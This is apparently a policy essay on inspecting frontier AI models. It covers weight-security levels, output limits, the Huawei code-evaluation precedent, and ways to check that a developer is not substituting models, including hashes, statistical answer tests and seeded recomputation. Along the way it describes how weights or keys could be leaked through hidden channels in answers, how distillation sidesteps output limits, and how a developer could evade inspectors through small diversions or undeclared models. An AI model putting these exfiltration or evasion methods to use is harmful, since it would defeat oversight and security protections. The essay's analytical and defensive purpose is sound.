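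At SL4, RAND also wants hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, for example with cables that can't carry more. Anthropic had limits on outgoing data by February 2026, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, points out that the company enforced them in its network, not in hardware. An intruder who gained control of the network might be able to remove them.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether output limits are extremely useful and cheap or ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on a hardware limit and states its assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That is true of an inspection but less obviously true of a public service that sends answers to millions of people. A limit on the inspectors' outputs doesn't restrict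 that service's traffic.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that a developer could tighten the limit on data leaving a service by compressing its answers, since text compresses much better than weights do. Compression would also let inspectors take more transcripts home under the same limit. It can help thieves too, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences.

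### What an output limit does not stop

Some secrets are small enough to fit under any practical limit. A hacked server can hide data in the word choices of an ordinary-looking answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on the model's answers that either catches a hidden sender or restricts how fast it can leak data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check that can run after every response. Some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses.

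At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or 34 tokens in each of 250 answers. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to decrypt them. The keys should therefore stay off any machine that answers the inspectors' questions, as far as the design allows.

A thief can also train an imitation on the model's answers, a method called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, says Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model gets noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. A 30-day inspection with a limit of 10 megabytes a day could release 10,000 transcripts of 30 kilobytes each, or about 5,000 words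 apiece. The limit therefore barely hinders distillation, even though it makes stealing the weights hopeless.

Inspectors can collect more complete transcripts than customers can. Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the full chain of thought, partly to make the model harder to imitate. Inspectors badly need the full chain of thought for query testing, but if they take away transcripts that include it, they take away the material that the summaries conceal. The developer could let inspectors read the reasoning on its premises and take away only the passages they cite. An imitation would still be a smaller loss than the weights, because it would gain only some of the model's skills.

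Design secrets can leak without a data connection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model, and note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some techniques. For these secrets, inspection may be riskier than giving the agency a copy of the weights, because a visitor to the developer's offices may overhear engineers discussing the next model, while an agency with the weights can study the architecture of only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge among people who each need only part of it. In an inspection, this means using a room away from the research floor and an escort who works on nothing else.

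### The people, code and records an inspection adds

Five inspectors would add little to the number of people with access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Far more people can query the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to Anthropic's models through its platforms for human feedback.

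Headcount is only a rough guide to the risk, because a foreign intelligence service would be particularly interested in a government inspector, and even more interested in one who visits several developers. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and inspectors are insiders while they are in the building.

The inspectors' code runs beside the weights, and even permitted operations can extract them. Inspectors would want to use popular debugging and interpretability software, but RAND notes that this software gives full access to the weights and so doesn't meet RAND's SL3 rules. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, current AI chips can't stop someone from combining permitted operations to get data out, so the developer can't rely on the hardware to block an extraction that its code reviewers miss.

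Fine-tuning during an inspection produces new copies of the weights. RAND warns about forgotten temporary copies and leftover training files. These would stay on the developer's machines but might lack the main file's protection.

Credentials held outside the company are a proven weakness. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach any weights. A government tester's key would be a similar target and might give access to a version of the model with no safeguards, so it should work only from approved machines.

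The agency also takes its findings away from the developer's site, and these may include prompts that defeat the filters, answers about pathogens, and the training examples that brought out a hidden skill. These records contain no weights, but they would save a thief who had the weights a lot of work. Government reviews of source code have raised similar fears. A government that tested its own copy would store the same records, so they are no reason to prefer a copy. But an agency has to protect them even if it never holds a model.

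### On site or by remote connection

RAND describes three ways for trusted people to work with weights at SL3. The developer can offer a fixed set of functions that its security team has approved. It can let people run any code but limit the output. Or it can put them in a room with an isolated network, where they can run anything and see any amount of output because they can't carry it away. Remote inspectors can use the first two, but the third requires a visit.

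A remote connection exposes the weights to more attackers than an on-site inspection does, because anyone on the internet can try to trick an inspector into revealing a password or break into an inspector's laptop. To exploit an on-site inspection, an attacker has to recruit one of the visitors or get something into the room, which is slower and riskier but not always expensive. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, with a hidden chip that gives full remote control of the computer it plugs into. The developer can guard against such devices by searching visitors and disabling the computers' ports. Visitors could take out very little of a terabyte of weights by memorizing it or writing it on paper.

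On-site inspection also fits better with where security is heading. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would keep a developer's most capable models on a network with no outside connections, so an official could not log in from an ordinary government office. The network could still span several buildings, joined by links that are each encrypted by at least two devices from different makers. Inspectors could work in a room near Washington that is part of the developer's network. The draft leaves open whether such long-distance links can withstand state attackers.

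Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap suggests how soon this might matter. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype networks, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its staff. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. The company has committed to embedding independent evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal on 15 December for how governments can support the evaluators' access.

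For ordinary queries, the convenience of a remote connection probably outweighs the added risk, since customers already query models remotely. Fine-tuning and work with activations are better done on site, at least for models that a state would try hard to steal.

### If the government's defences are better

Supporters of a government copy can fairly reply that some government facilities are better defended than any AI company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading developers at roughly SL3 in mid-2026, meaning they could probably stop criminals but not a determined state. Even that rating may be slightly generous, because SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers.

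According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers. The report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data and a ban on unapproved programs. The public version withholds caveats about six of the ten. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it keeps adding computing sites of uneven security and because closing off other ways to copy a model makes stealing the weights more attractive. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

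Governments have protections that companies can't easily buy. They can investigate people for security clearances, and they and their contractors can use encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than commercial devices. RAND wanted SL5 to match the protection given to top secret intelligence, and thought in 2024 that nobody could reach that level without help from the national security community.

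But the government's record is mixed. RAND's examples of severe breaches include American intelligence agencies that had invested heavily in security. Attackers used a subcontractor's stolen credentials to get into the Office of Personnel Management, which held tens of millions of records from background investigations. In 2008, malware from a USB device infected Defense Department computers. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to be isolated, make unintended connections about 300 times a year. The risk also depends on which agency gets the file, since a vault at a nuclear weapons laboratory is probably more secure than a server at the Commerce Department.

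Even if the government site were much more secure, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent against the developer's 5 (again, invented numbers), keeping a copy there would raise the total to 5.95 per cent. The total would stay at 5 per cent only if the developer's own risk fell to about 4 per cent. This could happen if the government offered the developer vetting, equipment and intelligence about attackers in return for the copy. But the government could offer the same help without taking a copy, and the total would then be about 4 per cent. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who is also the first-named author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to bring AI systems up to that level.

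Better government defences would reduce the total attack surface most if they protected the only copy of a model. If a developer doesn't sell a model, it could keep it in a single facility built to government standards, where officials could inspect it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a similar case, a company whose most valuable models do AI research internally. A model with paying customers has to run on the developer's servers all day, so a copy in the government's vault would be an extra one.

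## Whether inspectors can trust what the developer shows them

In an in-custody inspection, the developer owns the building, the machines and the logs, and inspectors test whatever model its staff load. A developer that wanted to mislead them could load an older, weaker version or a copy with extra safety training. It could also load the right weights but add stricter filters and an instruction to behave well. Staff could also load the wrong model by accident, because a large developer runs many versions at once and an engineer can pick the wrong file.

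A government copy only partly solves this, because the developer would also choose which file to hand over.

### Ten years of reading Huawei's code

Britain faced a similar problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. British telephone companies wanted Huawei's products, but officials worried about what might be inside them. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government.

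Huawei owned and funded the centre, as Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* notes, but the staff were about 40 security specialists vetted to the level of intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the government's side. In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

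The specialists read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment on replicas of British networks. In 2018 they finished 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many were elementary, such as default passwords. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) repeated this point.

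For most of the decade, though, the specialists could not confirm that the code they read was the code in British networks. Network equipment runs compiled programs, or binaries, so the centre had to compile the source code itself and get a binary equivalent to the one Huawei shipped. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that the first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it from 2017.

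Even with the full code, inspectors could not confirm that it matched the software Huawei shipped, because Huawei's process for compiling it was poorly controlled. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier products. Some of the tools were long out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number had different contents. HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. By the end of 2018, the centre had a repeatable build for one broadband product, but in a version that no British operator could install.

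The centre matched eight builds in 2019, nine years after it opened, but the NCSC described the matching as a bespoke project and doubted that Huawei could keep it up.

The HCSEC Oversight Board was slow to take seriously the missing link between what Huawei's evaluation centre tested and the products in use. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. A year later, its *2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance". The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, pointed out that much of the centre's testing might have been irrelevant to the products in use. A government that inspected the wrong AI model could similarly receive reassuring reports for years.

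American sanctions then disrupted the arrangement. In May 2020 new US export rules threatened to stop Huawei from sending products and designs to its own evaluation centre, and the NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing the risk was not viable while this lasted. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that November so the work could continue. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported that the quality of Huawei's software had not improved overall, and that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined. The next report was still unpublished nearly two years later, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

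In October 2022 the government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The announcement, *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), attributes the ban to the effect of the sanctions. The *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* also cites Chinese law and four years of Oversight Board findings. The centre therefore gave the government useful evidence, but the centre needed most of a decade to establish what it was inspecting.

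### How weights differ from Huawei's code

Weights are easier to match to what the developer runs than source code is, because nobody has to compile them. Inspectors can test the same file that the servers load. The main complication is that developers often convert a model to a more compact format before serving it, so inspectors also have to examine the converted file.

Getting the deployed version is harder. Telephone companies had Huawei's equipment in their own networks, so they had the binaries the centre needed for comparison, but most customers of an AI company have only the answers its servers send them.

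The Huawei specialists could also read the source code they received and spot weaknesses such as a default password. Nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at its weights, so inspectors of a model depend on tests and would be less likely to notice that a file had been swapped.

Huawei supplied five versions of a 5G base station to Britain's four operators, and the centre had to analyse each one. Inspectors of AI models would face much the same problem, because developers give different customers different versions, filters and instructions.

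### Other rooms where outsiders read secrets

Microsoft has let governments examine the source code of Windows since 2003. In 2014 it opened the first of its Transparency Centers, where officials can study the code in a controlled room but cannot take it away. Russia and China were among the early participants, so a company will evidently show a valuable secret to a government it has reason to distrust if access to a large market depends on it. But those governments also run Windows on their own computers and can examine it there, which they cannot do with a model that stays on its developer's servers.

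A dispute over Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) raised the opposite worry, that an inspection can reveal too much. Reuters reported in October 2017 that HPE had let a Russian contractor review the source code of ArcSight, software the Pentagon used to detect intrusions. The contractor was working for a Russian defence agency, whose approval HPE needed to sell the product to Russia's public sector. HPE said it had supervised the review at its own site outside Russia and that no code had left the premises. Former US intelligence officials were still concerned, because a reviewer can remember a flaw without copying anything. Nobody produced evidence that Russia had used the review for an attack.

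For model weights, the ArcSight problem applies mainly to what the inspectors find, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is short enough to memorise and may also work on other models.

American courts have set up review rooms for AI copyright cases. In a suit by a group of authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let their lawyers and experts examine its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but could not copy the data. In a separate suit by the New York Times, OpenAI provided virtual machines for searching the data remotely. That November, its engineers erased searches that the newspaper's experts had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the original folder structure and file names, and the experts had to redo a lot of work. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason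 to think the erasure was deliberate. The loss is a further reason for inspectors to keep their own copy of the log.

Lawyers in a court case can question engineers under oath, and a judge can punish a party that hides evidence. Most inspectors lack these powers. A court examining training data also has an easier task, because a training set is a fixed record, while a model's behaviour depends on its settings when it is run.

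### What arms inspectors do about secrets

Arms inspectors often have to work around legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on *managed access*, a country may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is not a violation. Similar rules could let an AI developer hide its research floor, but the weights are what inspectors would come to examine. Inspectors can also sample the residues that chemical production leaves, whereas a deleted model may leave very little evidence.

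An *information barrier* lets inspectors learn one fact about an object without learning anything else about it. American, Russian, British and Norwegian researchers have developed versions for nuclear warheads. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a processor compares the readings with agreed limits, and the inspector sees a green or red light. Each side may suspect the other of tampering with the equipment. They can reduce the risk by building several identical devices and letting the inspector choose one at random to use and another to take apart.

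Inspectors could choose their computers in a developer's building the same way. The light would be harder to reproduce for AI models, because weapons plutonium has a known radiation signature and nobody knows of a comparable signature for a dangerous model.

### Committing the developer to one set of weights

A cryptographic hash, which serves as a file's fingerprint, is the simplest defence against a swapped file. The developer deposits the hash of its weights file with the agency on a recorded date, before it knows what the inspectors will test. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so the developer cannot later substitute another model without detection.

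When the inspection starts, the inspectors compute the fingerprint of the file they are shown and compare it with the deposited fingerprint. They need a computer they trust, because a rigged one could print the expected fingerprint while loading a different file. They could bring their own sealed computer, which then stays in the building, or use one picked at random from a batch.

The same weights file behaves differently with another system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), another filter, or a low-rank adaptation, which leaves the main file unchanged. The developer should therefore deposit fingerprints of all of these, along with the weights, the serving program and its settings.

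Reading a whole file on each of thousands of servers would be slow, so inspectors can check individual blocks instead. The developer can divide a file the size of Kimi K3's into 1.56 million blocks of a megabyte each, hash every block, then hash the hashes in pairs until one remains, and deposit that final hash. If an inspector later picks a server and asks for a particular block, 21 further hashes are enough to prove that the block belongs to the original file. Fine-tuning the whole model changes weights throughout the file, so a few random blocks would normally expose an altered copy.

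This still does not prove that the server used the file to answer customers. Attestation can help where the model runs in a hardware enclave. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report reliably on the work they do. Where neither is available, inspectors have to examine the server's answers.

### Comparing the answers that inspectors and customers get

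Inspectors can open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, send prompts, and check whether the replies fit the model they inspected. The check has to be statistical because a model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test designed to catch companies that sell access to one model and quietly send some requests to a cheaper one. The tester runs the claimed model on each reply and measures how surprising the reply's tokens are to it. For a reply of *L* tokens the score is

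*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t*, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average there, *σ*ₜ² is the variance, and both sums run over all *L* tokens. The tester first adjusts for the provider's randomness setting, which shifts all the scores together, and then counts the replies with *z* above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the replies.

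The method needs the weights, so government inspectors would have to bring the replies into the developer's building and score them on the machine they trust. For 200 replies, the method requires less than 16 cents and eight minutes of chip time.

In trials on 26 honest services, the test's highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a substitute model, the test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one of these, the test never caught the older model at that rate of substitution, even with 400 requests. This is a serious gap for inspectors, because a developer trying to deceive them would probably use a model closely related to the real one.

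Other methods have related weaknesses. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by its choices among tools that do the same job, and caught the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that an honest provider may change those choices by editing its system prompt. It also warns that methods which match a service to the nearest known model can mistake a derivative, such as a copy with extra safety training, for the original. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also considers tests based only on outputs or style fragile against realistic substitution.

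### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors can get much stronger evidence by rerunning the same requests, if the developer records the *seed* that produces the random numbers used to pick each token. With the same weights, input, settings and seed, a second run should pick nearly the same tokens.

A model does not always pick the same tokens when it reruns a prompt, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the rounding. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order can depend on the chip and on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even with the randomness switched off. Serving systems such as *LLM-42* (2026) can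 remove this variation by checking tokens as they appear and redoing any that do not match.

Karvonen and colleagues measure the differences instead of trying to remove them. The verifier runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and recreates the random numbers from the seed. At each position, it compares the score of the provider's token with that of the token it would have chosen. A tiny gap suggests rounding, while repeated large gaps suggest another model or different settings.

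In tests on three models of up to 30 billion parameters, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly whether the provider had compressed the weights to four bits. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used different chips, the method could not reliably detect the two smallest changes on one model at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That model was a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, a design that adds rounding noise. Inspectors would therefore do best to use the same chips and software as the developer's servers.

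Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let inspectors verify what the developer shows them without a trusted copy, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

Sampling keeps the amount of recomputation small. Suppose a developer sends 1 per cent of requests to a different model, and each check would reveal it. The chance that a random check misses is 0.99, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one case is

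1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of requests the developer diverts, and is the same whether the service handles a million requests or a billion. As a rule of thumb, inspectors need three divided by that share to be 95 per cent confident of catching at least one diverted request. If the developer diverts one request in a thousand, they need 3,000 checks. A developer that diverts one in a million is practically safe from detection.

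If each check detects the other model only half the time, the chance of finding a case in 300 checks falls to 78 per cent. False alarms are a worse problem, because if 1 per cent of checks on an honest developer raise one, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one alarm, the same as the chance of catching the cheat with perfect checks. The inspectors must then compare the number of alarms, about three for an honest developer and six for the cheat, and would need more than 300 checks to tell the two apart with confidence.

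The sample also has to be random, and the developer must not be able to prepare for it. To prevent that, the developer could deposit a hash of each day's complete list of requests, answers and seeds before the inspectors choose which entries to open. The developer then can't rewrite an entry after the choice, though it could have left some out. The inspectors can check for omissions by looking for the requests they sent from their undercover accounts. If 1 per cent of entries are missing at random, 300 such requests would again reveal it with about 95 per cent probability. Some of the opened entries would be private conversations, so the recomputation should happen without anyone reading them.

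### Models the developer never mentions

All these methods start from a model that the developer has named. If the developer keeps another model for its own researchers and tells nobody, inspectors have no fingerprint to compare. They also have no public answers to sample, because the model has no customers. The hidden model could be the more dangerous one, since companies often have stronger models than those they sell.

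*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the declared uses of computing power from showing that no large undeclared uses exist. The second task involves accounting for the chips in known data centres and searching for unknown data centres. The paper proposes six kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. It concerns agreements between rival states, but a domestic regulator could use most of these methods.

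A hypothetical example shows how precise the accounting must be. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the company's records account for 90 per cent of them, and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The remaining tenth is enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the training threshold in Anthropic's proposal and almost a third of the one in S. 2938. The unexplained hours may be only idle time and failed experiments, but the company could also have used them to train a large model.

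Small changes to a declared model are even harder to find. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months, whereas fine-tuning can take a few chips a few hours. A developer could make an undeclared version with its safeguards removed while using far too little computing power for the accounting to detect.

Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get round the technical methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are ready now, although their effectiveness is uncertain.

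### Penalties, whistleblowers and surprise visits

Lying to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, punishable by up to five years in prison. A law could make this prohibition more useful by requiring a named executive to sign a complete list of the company's models, including internal ones, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. Omitting a model would then be a false statement by that executive, and much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

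Fines have to be large because detection is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for withholding access, up to $1 million a day, comes to $365 million over a year. If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost is $36.5 million. A company with revenue above $5 billion might accept that to avoid delaying an important release. British telecoms law is tougher. Operators that neglect their security duties can be fined up to 10 per cent of turnover, and the regulator, Ofcom, can inspect their premises and systems.

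Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against a hidden frontier model, because training one takes many people. As an invented example, suppose 50 employees know about the model and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent. If only five employees know, the chance is under 10 per cent. In practice, colleagues who share a loyalty or a fear of dismissal do not decide independently. Dividing secrets among small groups protects a model from spies but leaves fewer people who could report it. Employees need legal protection and an official with the clearance to hear their reports.

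A surprise visit can catch a developer before it has hidden evidence, but a model can be hidden quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching a country before they can enter a suspected site. A developer could delete or encrypt a model in a small fraction of that time. Chips and their power supplies are much harder to move, so a surprise visit is better for checking the developer's computing records than for finding a particular file. No country is known to have requested one of these visits, called challenge inspections, since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because a wrong accusation is embarrassing. Routine visits on random dates would not require an accusation.

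American law can allow unannounced inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. But they can get one without warning the business, and a neutral inspection schedule can be sufficient grounds.

The government could also station inspectors permanently at the largest developers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long done at nuclear power plants. Resident inspectors would not need to rely on surprise visits, and over several months they would have a fair chance of noticing a team or a hall of machines that the developer had not explained to them.
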